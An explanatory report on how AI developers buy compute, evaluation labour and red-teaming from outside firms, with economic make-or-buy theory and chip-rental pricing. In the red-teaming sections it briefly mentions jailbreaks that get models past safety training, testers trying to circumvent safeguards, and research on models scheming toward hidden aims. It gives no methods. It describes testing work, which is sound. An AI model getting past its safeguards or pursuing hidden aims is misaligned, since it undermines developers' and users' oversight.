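# Outside Provision of Compute, Evaluation Labour and Red-Teaming to AI Developers

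## What AI developers buy from outside firms

An AI developer is a company that trains and releases AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among the largest. Few developers produce everything a model needs, so they rent computing capacity (compute), pay people outside the company to write test questions and grade the model's answers (evaluation labour), and invite specialists to attack a model before its public release (red-teaming). An outside provider is any separate firm or body that supplies one of these services, paid or unpaid. A single compute contract can be worth tens of billions of dollars, but outside providers do some of the most important testing without charging the developer a fee.

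### Compute

Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, used to train and run AI models. Customers use the machines remotely, and the provider houses, powers and cools them. *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won’t Survive The AI Boom* (Burch and Margulies, 2026), an analysis for the investment firm Contrary, reports that the most popular form is now "bare metal", machines with no extra software, because AI companies prefer to use their own software.

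Hyperscalers and neoclouds supply most of the compute. Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius, Lambda and Nscale, mainly rent out AI chips. Rival developers occasionally sell compute too. In May 2026, Anthropic announced a deal to lease capacity from Elon Musk's xAI. Some sellers also buy compute. Microsoft has a five-year, $9.7 billion contract with the neocloud IREN, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV vs IREN vs NBIS*, and Meta has a five-year, $12 billion contract with Nebius.

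Computing power is basically priced by the chip-hour, the use of one chip for one hour. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists the H100, an Nvidia chip now about four years old, at $4.50 an hour on demand, meaning the customer can start and stop at will. The rate was $3.85 until the end of September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). CoreWeave lists eight H100s at $64.56 an hour, or $8.07 each. Both firms charge far less to customers who can tolerate interruption. CoreWeave charges them $22.24 an hour for eight H100s, and Nebius charges from $0.79 an hour for one, at a price that can change every 15 minutes.

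List prices are a poor guide to what large developers pay, because they mostly buy in blocks. Burch and Margulies describe the usual arrangement, a take-or-pay contract, under which the buyer pays for an agreed amount even if it uses less. The parties set the hourly price, the number of chips and the contract length. The buyer's credit matters as much as any of these, because neoclouds build mainly with borrowed money and their lenders rely on the buyer's payments. The price indices described in SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* cover contracts from one month to five years. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* gives an average contract length of five years, up from four.

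Longer commitments tend to bring lower rates. In north-west China in October 2026, an owner offered a machine with eight H100s for 87,000 yuan a month with a one-year minimum. In August, contracts of four to five years in the same region were priced at 75,000 to 76,000 yuan a month. SMM's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026) puts the premium for the shorter lease at about 15% but notes that the leases are not strictly comparable. Rents were also rising that autumn, which may explain part of the gap.

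Market totals for compute cover customers of every kind, and none isolates AI developers' spending. Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) puts neocloud revenue above $25 billion for 2025. The same firm's total for all cloud infrastructure services was $167.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. About a third of that, or roughly $56 billion, was specific to AI, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Individual commitments give a better indication of the scale of one developer's purchases. Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda in 2026, according to figures from the analyst firm GlobalData in IT-Online's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (2026).

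### Evaluation labour

Evaluation labour is the human work of writing test tasks, grading model outputs and giving expert judgements. The developer might receive a few hundred programming problems with a marking scheme, many thousands of graded answers, or a biologist's opinion on whether a model's advice would help someone in a laboratory.

Evaluation work can be divided into stages, each done by different people. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in 2025 in which several governments' AI safety institutes tested AI agents. Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing, and Adan and colleagues found no documented case of Kenya running the models. The exercise was not commercial,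 but a developer can divide the work in the same way, buying the task-writing or the grading from outside and keeping the rest in-house.

The main commercial suppliers are human-data companies, including Surge AI, Scale, Micro1 and Prolific, which recruit workers and match them to jobs. They can charge by the task when tasks are uniform, such as picking the better of two answers. An hourly rate makes more sense for a scarce specialist whose problem may take twenty minutes or two days.

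A few of their customers are very large. Sacra's *Surge Turns Vendors Into Safety Stack* estimates that Surge took in $1.2 billion in 2024 from roughly 12 major AI labs, an average of around $100 million each. This estimate is two years old, comes from one research firm and covers only one supplier. It also includes work other than evaluation, since Surge's workers rate answers that developers use to train their models. The estimate shows that the business is large and concentrated, but it is not a sound measure of the market's size.

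### Red-teaming and testing

Red-teaming is deliberately trying to make a model or system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. Red-teamers write prompts designed to make the model fail, rather than comparing answers it has already produced, as graders do. These prompts include jailbreaks, which get a model past its safety training. The developer receives a description of the failures and how to reproduce them. Surge sells both red-teaming and grading.

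Developers also buy outside testing for purposes other than attacking their models. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, distinguishes three purposes. For confirmation, outsiders check the developer's own tests, for instance by rerunning them. For robustness, they apply their own methods, including red-teaming. For supplementation, they lend the developer expertise or extra staff. A company that wants a biosecurity specialist for a month is therefore buying a different service from one that wants its safety claims checked, although both may call the purchase external assessment.

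The providers include research organisations, government bodies and freelance researchers. METR tests how well models can do AI research on their own, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems in models before release and that the developers then fixed them. Freelance researchers report flaws through public channels. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve reporting systems, including Anthropic's on the platform HackerOne, OpenAI's on Bugcrowd and Google's own.

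Payment varies as much as the providers do:

- An engagement has a fixed scope and a fee, like a consultant's project.
- A retainer is a standing fee that keeps a team available.
- A bounty rewards a researcher for each valid flaw, within limits that the developer sets. Google, for example, defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts only three of them in its vulnerability programme.
- A grant supports a line of research, and may come from a charity or a government instead of the developer.

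A newer arrangement embeds outside evaluators in the company, with privileges like those of employees. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to do this in September 2026. Anthropic then joined with the consultancy Accenture to set up an evaluation practice.

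None of the totals above measures the size of the red-teaming market. Some of the work has no price, some is counted in the revenue of human-data companies, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access to non-public information through custom contracts whose terms are rarely public.

| Service | What the developer receives | Typical outside providers | How providers charge |
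|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Use of chips in the provider's data centre | Hyperscalers, neoclouds | By the chip-hour, or for a block of chips over months or years |
| Evaluation labour | Test tasks, grades, expert judgements | Human-data companies, individual experts | By the task or expert hour |
| Red-teaming and testing | Findings about a model's failures and dangerous abilities | Research organisations, human-data companies, consultancies, government institutes, freelance researchers | By engagement, retainer, bounty or grant; sometimes no fee |

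### Two meanings of "third party"

The phrase "third party" can mislead people reading about these purchases, because it has different meanings in business and in the literature on evaluation.

In business, a third party is any outside supplier. Asianet Newsable uses "third-party capacity" for a New Jersey site where DataOne runs the facility that Nebius depends on. Financial regulators use the term in the same way. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes guidance from the United Arab Emirates' central bank that tells financial institutions to have qualified external parties review their AI vendors, which it calls "third-party AI providers", every year.

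Sources disagree about what counts as third-party testing. Longpre and colleagues call testing first-party when the developer does it, second-party when the developer contracts it out, and third-party when it is independent of the developer. A red team that the developer pays is therefore a second party, however skilled and honest its members are. The Frontier Model Forum, however, applies "third-party" to assessors whom developers themselves engage, including specialists who only supplement an internal team. Brundage and colleagues want third-party auditors to be free of commercial and political influence. A company can therefore truthfully announce a third-party assessment that meets the Forum's definition but not a stricter one.

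It is safer to say "outside provider" for any supplier and to keep "independent evaluator" for an outside evaluator with no commercial or ownership tie to the developer it examines. Even then, independence is not always clear-cut. Some developers give safety researchers free credits for using their models, and Adan and colleagues treat an evaluator that relies on such credits as only partly in control of its own resources, since the company can withdraw them. The distinction hardly matters for compute, because nobody relies on a cloud company to judge the model that runs on its chips.

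### One model from training to release

A developer planning to release a new model buys compute first, perhaps a year or more ahead. It signs a multi-year contract for a large cluster of chips, and the provider may need the signed contract before it can borrow the money to buy the chips. Delivery can be late. Nebius, for example, moved some of its planned capacity into the second quarter of 2027 after power supply problems at a New Jersey site.

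Once the cluster is running, training uses it around the clock. Developers also buy evaluation labour while the model is still being trained. Workers at a human-data company compare the model's answers, and the developer uses their ratings for further training. Outside biologists and security specialists write tasks to test whether the model has dangerous abilities. The Frontier Model Forum advises that outside review of these test designs is most useful at this early stage, because the developer can still change them.

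Most red-teaming takes place once the model is nearly finished. Testers first examine what the model can do, and the developer may give them a version with little safety training so that its underlying abilities are visible. The developer then adds safeguards, and a second set of testers tries to get around them. A government institute may run its own tests during the same weeks.

After release, the developer needs compute to serve millions of users, who send more requests at some hours than at others, so it may rent extra chips by the hour on top of its long-term contract. It also continues testing through bounties and repeat engagements, because some of the most dangerous attacks may come to light only when many strangers try to attack the model.

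A neocloud needs only payment from its customer, but a red team also needs access to the developer's model before it can start testing, and often needs documents and computing time from the developer too.

### Fixed and variable cost

The developer in this example must choose several times between fixed capacity and variable capacity, which it pays for only when it uses it. The developer pays for fixed capacity in advance, and the cost is the same whether or not anyone uses it, because the developer owns the capacity or has firmly reserved it.

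A developer that needs up to 1,000 chips for a year might reserve them at $2.50 per chip-hour, an invented price, or rent them on demand at Nebius' listed $4.50. Reserving them for all 8,760 hours of the year costs $21.9 million, however much they are used. Renting costs $39.4 million if the chips run all year and $19.7 million if they run half the time. The two options cost the same when utilisation, the share of available capacity in use, is 2.50 ÷ 4.50, or about 56%. Reserving is cheaper above that level, but renting would have been cheaper below it, because the developer pays for reserved chips even when they are idle. At 50% utilisation, each hour of use on a reserved chip costs $5.00.

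The cost of salaried staff per model also depends on how many models a company releases. Ten red-teamers who together cost $4 million a year (another invented figure) cost $400,000 per model if the company releases ten models that year, and $2 million per model if it releases two. The Frontier Model Forum gives this as one reason to use outside firms, because a developer can then call on specialists "without maintaining large standing teams" for every kind of risk.

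A variable cost for the buyer can be a fixed cost for the provider. A neocloud that rents out chips by the hour has already paid for them, and a research organisation has to pay salaries between engagements. An expert who works by the task earns nothing in a week without tasks. Outsourcing can reduce total idle time if a provider's customers are busy at different times. If all developers are busy in the same weeks, outsourcing mostly changes who pays for the idle time.

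### The questions these purchases raise

Companies in other industries tend to buy standard inputs that many suppliers offer, and to make for themselves what is specific to their business or hard to check. AI developers don't always seem to follow this pattern. An hour on an H100 looks like a standard input, but developers also sign five-year contracts for clusters that the provider has yet to build, which look much less standard.

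Contracts also determine who bears the risk of idle capacity. The developer bears it under a take-or-pay contract, the cloud company under on-demand rental, and the worker under payment by the task. Whoever bears the risk will want something in return.

Of the three services, red-teaming is the hardest to buy reliably. A developer can count the chip-hours it received and spot-check a batch of graded answers, but it has no similar way to check a red team's report of finding nothing serious. Neither does anyone outside the company who has to decide whether to trust the result.

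## Why firms make some inputs and buy others

A make-or-buy decision is a firm's choice between producing an input itself and buying it from another firm. Vertical integration means owning a stage of production whose output the firm could buy from another firm. In *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries*, a survey of evidence from many industries, Lafontaine and Slade (2007) put the value of transactions inside US firms at roughly the value of transactions in markets. Since the 1930s, economists have offered several explanations of how firms make this choice, not all of which agree.

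### The cost of using a market

Economists in the 1930s usually described prices as directing production. When steel becomes more expensive, for example, people use less of it. Inside a firm, however, a worker moves from one department to another because a manager tells him to. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why anyone would replace prices with orders, and answered that using markets costs money. A buyer has to find out the relevant prices, then negotiate and conclude a contract for each exchange.

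A long contract saves some of this work, but the buyer cannot foresee exactly what it will want in three years. The contract therefore sets only the limits of what the supplier must do, and the buyer fills in the details later. Once the buyer is directing the supplier's work, the relationship starts to resemble a firm. Coase thought this mattered more for services, especially labour, than for goods, because a buyer of goods can state the main items in advance.

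Management has costs as well. As a firm takes on more activities, each extra one becomes harder to organise and managers make more mistakes. The firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out in the market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organise it.

The reasoning is sound but hard to test, since nobody observes these costs directly. Williamson (1979), in *Transaction-Cost Economics*, quotes a fellow economist's complaint that suitably chosen transaction costs can rationalise almost anything. Later writers tried to answer it by identifying which transactions are costly to carry out in a market, and why.

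### The size of the market

*The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market* (Stigler, 1951) starts from the cost of production. It treats a firm as a bundle of functions, such as storing materials, making parts and selling the product. Some functions become cheaper per unit as their volume grows, so a firm would like to leave them to a specialist that serves many customers. A young industry may be too small to support a specialist, so each firm does the work itself.

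His example is cotton mills, each of which at first built its own machine shop to construct and repair its machines. If a shop costs $10 million a year to run (an invented figure), however many mills it serves, a mill with its own shop pays the full amount, but five mills sharing a specialist could pay $2 million each. The first specialist has no competitors, but it cannot charge a mill more than the mill would spend doing the work itself. As the industry grows further, more specialists enter and compete.

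Other functions cost more per unit as volume grows. For these, Stigler expected firms to make some of what they need and buy the rest, as carmakers might with engine castings.

Stigler concluded that growing industries usually break up into specialists and that declining industries reintegrate, because the specialists no longer have enough volume to survive. His figures give this modest support. Among US manufacturing companies with several plants, the share in which one plant supplied another fell from 13.0% of 4,635 companies in 1919 to 10.0% of 5,625 in 1937. Stigler admitted that the data were inconclusive, since companies with several plants had probably grown in importance over the same period. The Birmingham gun trade, which employed about 5,800 people in 1861, is a more vivid example. The typical master gun-maker had no factory, but bought barrels, locks and triggers from independent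 makers and passed them along a chain of independent craftsmen for assembly. Stigler recommended the example to people who believe that transactions between firms are expensive and those within firms are free.

He also described when the pattern fails. During and just after the Second World War, price controls left American manufacturers unable to buy all the materials they wanted at the official price, and many merged with their suppliers to get around the controls. A German coal cartel's high prices likewise led steel companies, Krupp among them, to acquire their own mines. Buyers in a growing industry may therefore integrate if supply is rationed or monopolised.

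Later theorists reached compatible results with formal models. Elberfeld (2002), in *Market size and vertical integration*, confirmed Stigler's hypothesis for competitive markets with free entry. *Entry and Vertical Disintegration* adds a coordination problem that can prevent efficient specialists from appearing, because a specialist will not enter until customers are ready to buy, while customers will not close their own operations until a specialist exists. Langlois (2003), in *The vanishing hand*, described the large integrated corporations of American industrial history as a temporary episode in a much longer trend towards specialisation.

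### Specific assets and hold-up

In Stigler's account, buyers can rely on their suppliers once the suppliers exist. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) examines what happens when buyers cannot. The problem depends on asset specificity, the degree to which an investment loses value if its owner moves it to another customer or use. A specific investment exposes its owner to hold-up, in which the other party waits until the money has been spent and then uses the owner's dependence to force better terms for itself.

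In their example, the owner of a printing press installs it for a publisher at an agreed $5,500 a day. Fixed costs are $4,000 a day and operating costs are $1,500, so the owner just breaks even. The press would earn the equivalent of $1,000 a day if moved elsewhere. A second publisher nearby would pay at most $3,500 a day for the printing service.

Once the press is installed, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and cut its offer to just above $3,500 a day. The owner's best choice is to accept, even though he now loses almost $2,000 a day on his original investment. The publisher can take this amount because the agreed price was $5,500 and the next best customer would pay only $3,500. Without the second publisher, the owner would have $3,000 a day at risk, which is the agreed price less operating costs and the $1,000 the press could earn elsewhere.

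The press owner can also exploit the publisher. A newspaper that misses a morning cannot sell that day's edition later, so an owner who threatens to stop the press can demand a higher price. Klein and colleagues use this to explain why newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers generally do not. A book publisher can delay printing and can use a printer anywhere in the country.

A contract can protect both sides only partly, because full protection would require them to foresee every contingency and prove any breach in court. The buyer can also pay the supplier a premium on future business, which the supplier would lose if it cheated. The premium has to be worth more than the gain from cheating. At a discount rate of 10%, a supplier that could gain $10 million by cheating once would need a premium of more than $1 million a year, continuing indefinitely. Klein and colleagues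 assume that, as the amount at risk grows, the cost of such protection rises faster than the cost of owning the asset. Their conclusion that firms will tend to own highly specific assets and contract for the rest depends on this assumption, which they call crucial.

Their best-known case is General Motors and Fisher Body, which made car bodies. In 1919 the two companies signed a ten-year contract under which General Motors agreed to buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher. The commitment protected Fisher, which had to invest in specialised machinery, but it left General Motors open to overcharging. The contract therefore set the price at cost plus 17.6%, limited it to what Fisher charged other carmakers for similar bodies, and provided for arbitration. Demand then shifted sharply towards closed bodies, which made up more than 65% of General Motors' output by 1924. General Motors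 considered the price too high, and Fisher refused to build plants next to General Motors' assembly lines. In 1926 General Motors completed its purchase of Fisher. Scholars still dispute how far Fisher exploited its position, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the argument than as proof.

Williamson adopted the idea of specific investment and combined it with the frequency and uncertainty of transactions. He starts from the premise that buying is normally cheaper, because a supplier can work at a larger scale and pool the demands of customers who need it at different times. Specific investment reduces that advantage. Many suppliers may bid for a contract, but once the winner has built special equipment or trained its staff, buyer and seller depend on each other. Human skill can create this dependence as strongly as machinery. Williamson recalls a machine for blowing light bulbs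 that failed for a year in Hungary to produce one flawless bulb, while an identical machine ran successfully in Germany.

He then matched types of transaction to ways of organising them:

| | Standard investment | Partly specific investment | Highly specific investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional purchase | Market purchase, such as standard equipment | Contract with outside arbitration, such as customised equipment | Contract with outside arbitration, such as building a plant |
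| Recurrent purchase | Market purchase, such as standard material | Long-term relationship between separate firms, such as customised material | Common ownership, such as plants that feed each other on one site |

The middle column contains arrangements other than simple purchase or ownership. Firms can keep a partly specific relationship going for years by leaving room to adjust its terms. Williamson expected quantities to be easier to adjust than prices, because a lower price for the buyer is a direct loss to the seller and each suspects the other's motives. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, Williamson (1985) argued more generally that firms govern their contracts mainly through arrangements they design themselves, with the courts playing a secondary role.

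Greater uncertainty leaves more gaps in these contracts and pushes firms towards ownership, or towards redesigning the product to use a standard input. Williamson expected that uncertainty would fall and contracting would become easier as an industry matures. Stigler's theory predicts the same trend for a different reason.

### What ownership changes

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, found a gap in this reasoning. Suppose a buyer acquires its supplier, keeps the former owner as manager, pays the old contract price and lets him keep the division's profit. If ownership only reduced conflict, this arrangement would be at least as good as the original contract, and nothing would limit mergers. Becoming an employee also doesn't make the former owner less self-interested.

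They argue that ownership confers residual rights of control, the right to decide everything that a contract leaves open. A publisher may contract with a printer for a certain number of copies. If the book sells unexpectedly well and the contract does not mention a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether to print one. The publisher and printer can still bargain, but the owner of the press is in a stronger position.

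The rest of the argument concerns the effort or money that each side must invest beforehand and that a contract cannot specify. Each side knows that they will later bargain over the gains. A stronger bargaining position brings a larger share, and so a stronger reason to invest. When one firm buys another, the buyer's incentive to invest rises and the acquired manager's falls. Ownership should therefore go to the party whose investment matters more. If both investments matter, the firms may do better to stay separate.

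Lafontaine and Slade show the trade-off in a simplified version of the model. A manufacturer and a supplier each choose an amount to invest, *i*, at a cost of ½*i*². Each unit adds *b* to their joint gains if they reach agreement, but only *d* to the investor's position if talks fail. They split the gains from agreement equally, so each invests ½(*b* + *d*). This is less than the efficient amount, *b*, because *d* is always smaller than *b*. Owning the supplier's plant raises the owner's *d*.

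An example with invented values shows when buying the plant is worthwhile. For the manufacturer, *b* is 10, and *d* is 8 if it owns the plant and 2 if it does not. It invests 9 as owner and 6 otherwise, which produces gains, net of the cost of investment, of 49.5 and 42. For the supplier, *b* is 4, and *d* is 3.2 with the plant and 0.8 without it. It invests 3.6 or 2.4, for net gains of 7.92 or 6.72. If the manufacturer buys the plant from the supplier, the net gain from its own investment rises by 7.5 and the net gain from the supplier's falls by 1.2, so the purchase is worthwhile. If the supplier's investment were the more valuable one, the same purchase would reduce the total net gain.

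Grossman and Hart applied the argument to insurance. An agent who owns his client list can move clients to another insurer, so he has good reason to look after them, while an insurer that owns the list can safely spend money on building it. Property and casualty policies come up for renewal often, and good service affects whether clients stay. Agents who owned their lists generated about 65% of premiums in property and casualty insurance, against about 12% in life insurance, where clients switch less. This pattern fits the theory, although the two kinds of insurance also differ in other ways.

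Under the theory, there are also cases in which ownership achieves little. Grossman and Hart imagine a client who buys a law firm with only one lawyer. The client now owns the office but may be no better able than before to make the lawyer provide a special service.

The hold-up theorists and Grossman and Hart disagree about what a buyer should do when a supplier's know-how becomes more valuable within their relationship but not outside it. Klein and colleagues, and Williamson, imply that the buyer should integrate, because the parties have more to fight over. Grossman and Hart imply that the buyer should leave the supplier independent, because his incentive now matters more. Evidence that specific assets and ownership occur together supports the hold-up account, but it cannot rule out Grossman and Hart's without information on whose investment mattered.

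### Evidence from many industries

Most of the evidence concerns hold-up. Lafontaine and Slade grouped studies by type of specificity and recorded whether each type made integration more likely. The counts below cover 22 results, and some studies appear in more than one row.

| Type | What the investment is tied to | Results pointing to integration | Of these, statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
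| Physical | Tools or equipment made for one use | 5 of 5 | 3 |
| Human | Training worth more inside the relationship | 6 of 7 | 6 |
| Dedicated | Capacity built for one large buyer | 3 of 3 | 2 |
| Site | Plants located next to each other | 2 of 3 | 1 |
| Temporal | Supplies needed on a strict schedule | 4 of 4 | 3 |

The studies cover industries including aerospace parts, naval shipbuilding and trucking. The only significant result in the opposite direction comes from footwear, where frequent fashion changes made manufacturers less likely to own shops.

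Such agreement is unusual in economics, but the studies share some weaknesses. Most compare firms at a single moment, and many rely on managers' own ratings of how specialised an input is. Measures of training may partly capture how complicated the work is. Lafontaine and Slade acknowledge these problems but still consider the combined evidence strong enough to overcome much of the doubt. The studies also generally count a contract as a market transaction, however long it lasts. Their results therefore show when firms own an input, but provide much less evidence on when they choose a five-year contract over a one-month one.

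Incentives also affect whether firms make an input or buy it. An employee on a fixed wage is protected from bad luck but has less reason to work hard, while an independent contractor keeps the profit and bears the risk. Lafontaine and Slade report that chains use independent franchisees more when the local operator's effort matters more, and run more outlets themselves when brand value matters more.

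### Drug trials

Pharmaceutical companies have contracted out parts of their clinical trials since the 1980s, and their choices show what happens when effort is hard to measure. In *Capturing Knowledge within and across Firm Boundaries* (2004), Azoulay examined 6,826 trials that 53 firms sponsored between 1995 and 1999. He also interviewed staff at six pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies and seven of their suppliers, known as contract research organisations.

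He studied monitoring, which involves recruiting the doctors who run a trial and supervising their work. Some of it is routine, such as checking that the forms a doctor submits match the patient records, and a manager can count the forms and errors. Monitors also have to notice problems. In one trial, they found that private clinics were enrolling patients much more slowly than academic hospitals. The clinics had to send lung biopsies to an outside laboratory, so patients waited days to learn whether they were eligible. The company replaced the biopsy with a specialised X-ray, and enrolment improved.

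A contractor paid for accurate forms has little reason to look for such problems. If a buyer rewards only what it can measure, the contractor will put less effort into everything else. An employer, by contrast, can pay a flat salary and let a manager judge all of an employee's work. Azoulay therefore expected companies to outsource trials that consisted mostly of data handling and to keep in-house those in which monitors had to produce new knowledge. He used the share of academic doctors in a trial as his main indicator of the second kind, and found the pattern he expected after controlling for several alternative explanations. The indicator is indirect, since academic hospitals may differ from private clinics in other ways, but he got similar results using other features of the trials.

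Hold-up over machinery cannot explain this result, because the work needed little more than ordinary computers, which any customer could use. The buyer gave up the right to decide who worked on its project. Managers complained that suppliers promised experienced teams and sent beginners. The managers could not enforce the promise, because neither they nor a court could tell whether an experienced employee had left by choice or the supplier had moved him to another client.

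Firms outsourced 29% of this work on average, and the median firm outsourced 20%. Few went to either extreme, with five outsourcing none of it and two outsourcing all of it. Economists call making and buying the same input "tapered integration".

### Airlines and chip factories

Large US airlines use regional carriers to fly many of their short routes. They own some of these carriers and hire others, which often have lower labour costs. In a 2009 study, the economists Silke Forbes and Mara Lederman reasoned that contracts work well enough on a normal day but not when a storm disrupts the schedule. The large airline then wants to delay or cancel whichever flights do least damage to its whole network, while an independent carrier cares about its own flights and costs. Airlines should therefore prefer to own the carrier where such disruptions are frequent or expensive. Forbes and Lederman compared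 routes and found, as they expected, that ownership was more common on those with worse weather and those more closely tied into the airline's network. An aircraft can easily fly for another customer, so the difficulty lay in quickly making decisions that no contract had settled in advance.

Chip-making moved the other way, towards separation. Early chip companies generally designed their products and made them in their own factories. TSMC, founded in Taiwan in 1987, built its business on manufacturing other companies' designs. Nvidia has never needed its own chip factory, and its rival AMD spun off its factories in 2009. This is close to what Stigler described. A modern factory costs billions of dollars, and a manufacturer with many customers can keep it busy more easily than most designers could alone.

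Technical standards made the split workable. The manufacturer publishes detailed rules for its production process, and the designer delivers a file that follows them. Most of the equipment can then produce chips for any customer. The masks, which carry the pattern of one design, are useless to anyone else, and the customer normally pays for them. Carmakers similarly own the dies that stamp their body panels.

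The arrangement also requires designers to show their plans to a company that works for their rivals. TSMC sells no chips of its own design, so it has little to gain from copying a customer's product and would risk losing a lot of business. Azoulay noted something similar in drug trials, where companies worried little about losing secrets because their contractors could not realistically market a competing drug.

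### Five predictions

These theories and cases suggest five predictions about what a firm will buy, each of which evidence from AI could contradict.

1. *Specialists multiply as the market grows.* More customers allow a specialist to spread its fixed costs, as Stigler argued. They also reduce hold-up: in the printing example, a second publisher willing to pay $5,400 would leave the press owner with only $100 a day at risk. Developers that took over more of their suppliers' work while demand grew would count against the prediction, unless shortages or a lack of competing suppliers had forced them to.

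2. *Firms buy standard inputs and make specific ones.* This has the broadest support of the five. A long contract for a partly specific input is compatible with it, since Williamson expected exactly that. A firm that bought highly specific inputs on short contracts, with no protection for either side, would be harder to explain.

3. *Firms meet steady demand with committed capacity and buy extra for the peaks.* Stigler's carmakers follow a version of this rule, and Dennis Carlton later modelled the choice under uncertain demand. The saving from sharing a supplier can be large when customers are busy at different times. If 25 customers have equally variable and unrelated demands, a supplier serving all of them needs about a fifth as much spare capacity per customer as each would need alone.

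4. *Work whose quality is hard to measure stays inside.* Drug trials provide the closest evidence. The prediction is weaker for work that depends on one or two people's judgement, because hiring them may not make their judgement any easier to check, as Grossman and Hart's example of the lawyer suggests.

5. *Knowledge valuable to rivals stays inside.* A buyer can take back a machine at the end of a contract but cannot take back what a supplier has learned, and it may struggle to prove that the supplier used it elsewhere. The evidence for this prediction is the thinnest. Chip designers hand over some of their most valuable information, so the supplier's ability to profit from a secret may matter more than the value of the secret itself.

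The predictions can conflict over a single purchase. A specialist may have the scale that favours buying under the first prediction, but do work that outsiders cannot easily judge, which favours keeping it in-house under the fourth. The theories provide no common measure for weighing the two. Drug companies often dealt with the conflict by dividing the work, sending routine trials to contractors and keeping those that depended on their own staff's judgement.

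## Owning, reserving or renting capacity

A developer can buy its own chips, reserve a provider's chips for months or years, or rent chips on demand. On-demand rental has become very flexible. *Agora* (2025), a paper on chip pricing, surveyed six neoclouds and four hyperscalers and found several that charge by the second, with separate prices for AI chips, ordinary processors and memory. These offers mostly serve customers who sign up online and can easily switch provider. List prices don't show how much customers spend this way.

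If developers behave like firms in other industries, they will own or reserve capacity for steady demand and rent the rest. How much they should own or reserve depends on prices, how uncertain their demand is, and whether they can rent chips when they need them.

### Break-even utilisation

If a committed chip costs *r* an hour and an on-demand chip costs *p*, committing is cheaper than renting on demand once utilisation exceeds *r*/*p*.

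In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals from neoclouds was $2.74 an hour, and the median advertised on-demand rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Using these figures as stand-ins for *r* and *p* respectively, the break-even point is 2.74 ÷ 3.53, or about 78%.

The break-even point is sensitive to the prices. If *r* stays at $2.74, the break-even point is 61% at Nebius' on-demand list price of $4.50 and 34% at CoreWeave's $8.07.

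Whether reserving saves money also depends on the length of the commitment. *Shaved Ice* (Stokely, Nadgir and colleagues, 2025) studies how Snowflake, a data-analysis company, buys computing capacity from large cloud providers. It lists discounts of 27% to 37% for one-year commitments and 50% to 55% for three-year ones, on ordinary cloud machines rather than AI chips. One Amazon machine costs 72% of the on-demand price on a one-year commitment and 48% on a three-year one. The longer commitment has a lower break-even point, but the buyer has to keep the machine busy for much longer. If the one-year price stays the same, three years at 48% cost as much as two one-year commitments at 72%, so the three-year commitment is cheaper only if the buyer will need the machine for more than two years.

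The hourly cost of owning a chip is harder to know in advance, because it depends on how long the chip remains useful. Suppose a chip costs $60,000, including its server, network and financing, plus $0.70 an hour for power and housing (all invented figures). If it runs constantly for five years, it costs $2.07 an hour. If the owner has to replace it after three years, it costs $2.98 an hour. Owning would be cheaper than reserving at $2.74 an hour only if the chip lasted more than about three years and four months.

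Forecasts of a chip's useful life have been unreliable. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* noted that the list price of an A100, an older Nvidia chip, fell from $3.10 an hour in 2021 to $1.50 in 2025. McKinsey expected the much newer B200 to fall from $4.40 to $2.20 over five years. But EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200's implied rental price at $9.52 in late November 2026. The two B200 figures come from different measures, but the price has clearly risen rather than fallen.

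Rising prices favour owners over customers with reservations. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, some for another four years. An owner would have kept the benefit of the chip's longer life, while a customer whose reservation ended had to pay the current market rate.

### Advertised prices and actual payments

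The gap between $2.74 and $3.53 is more than a discount for commitment, and EconoTimes warns against comparing the two figures directly. The lower one comes from completed rentals, weighted towards large ones and adjusted for extreme values. The higher one is the median of 36 listings from 34 providers, whether or not anyone rented at those prices. Large customers usually negotiate lower rates, so an index that gives them more weight tends to be below the median list price.

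Providers also usually leave on-demand list prices unchanged for long periods, according to SemiAnalysis. They raise prices if their chips stay fully booked and cut them if too many stand idle. In the meantime, demand affects utilisation rather than price, so during a shortage there may be no chips available at the advertised rate.

A seller may offer committed customers a discount even if they cost no less to serve. Bergemann and Wang (2025), in *Optimal Pricing of Cloud Services*, model a buyer who has only a rough idea of how much it will need and a seller who knows even less. The seller earns most by offering lower prices to buyers who expect heavy use, in return for larger fixed payments. Buyers who expect to need little prefer a higher price and a smaller commitment, so the discount helps the seller tell the two groups apart.

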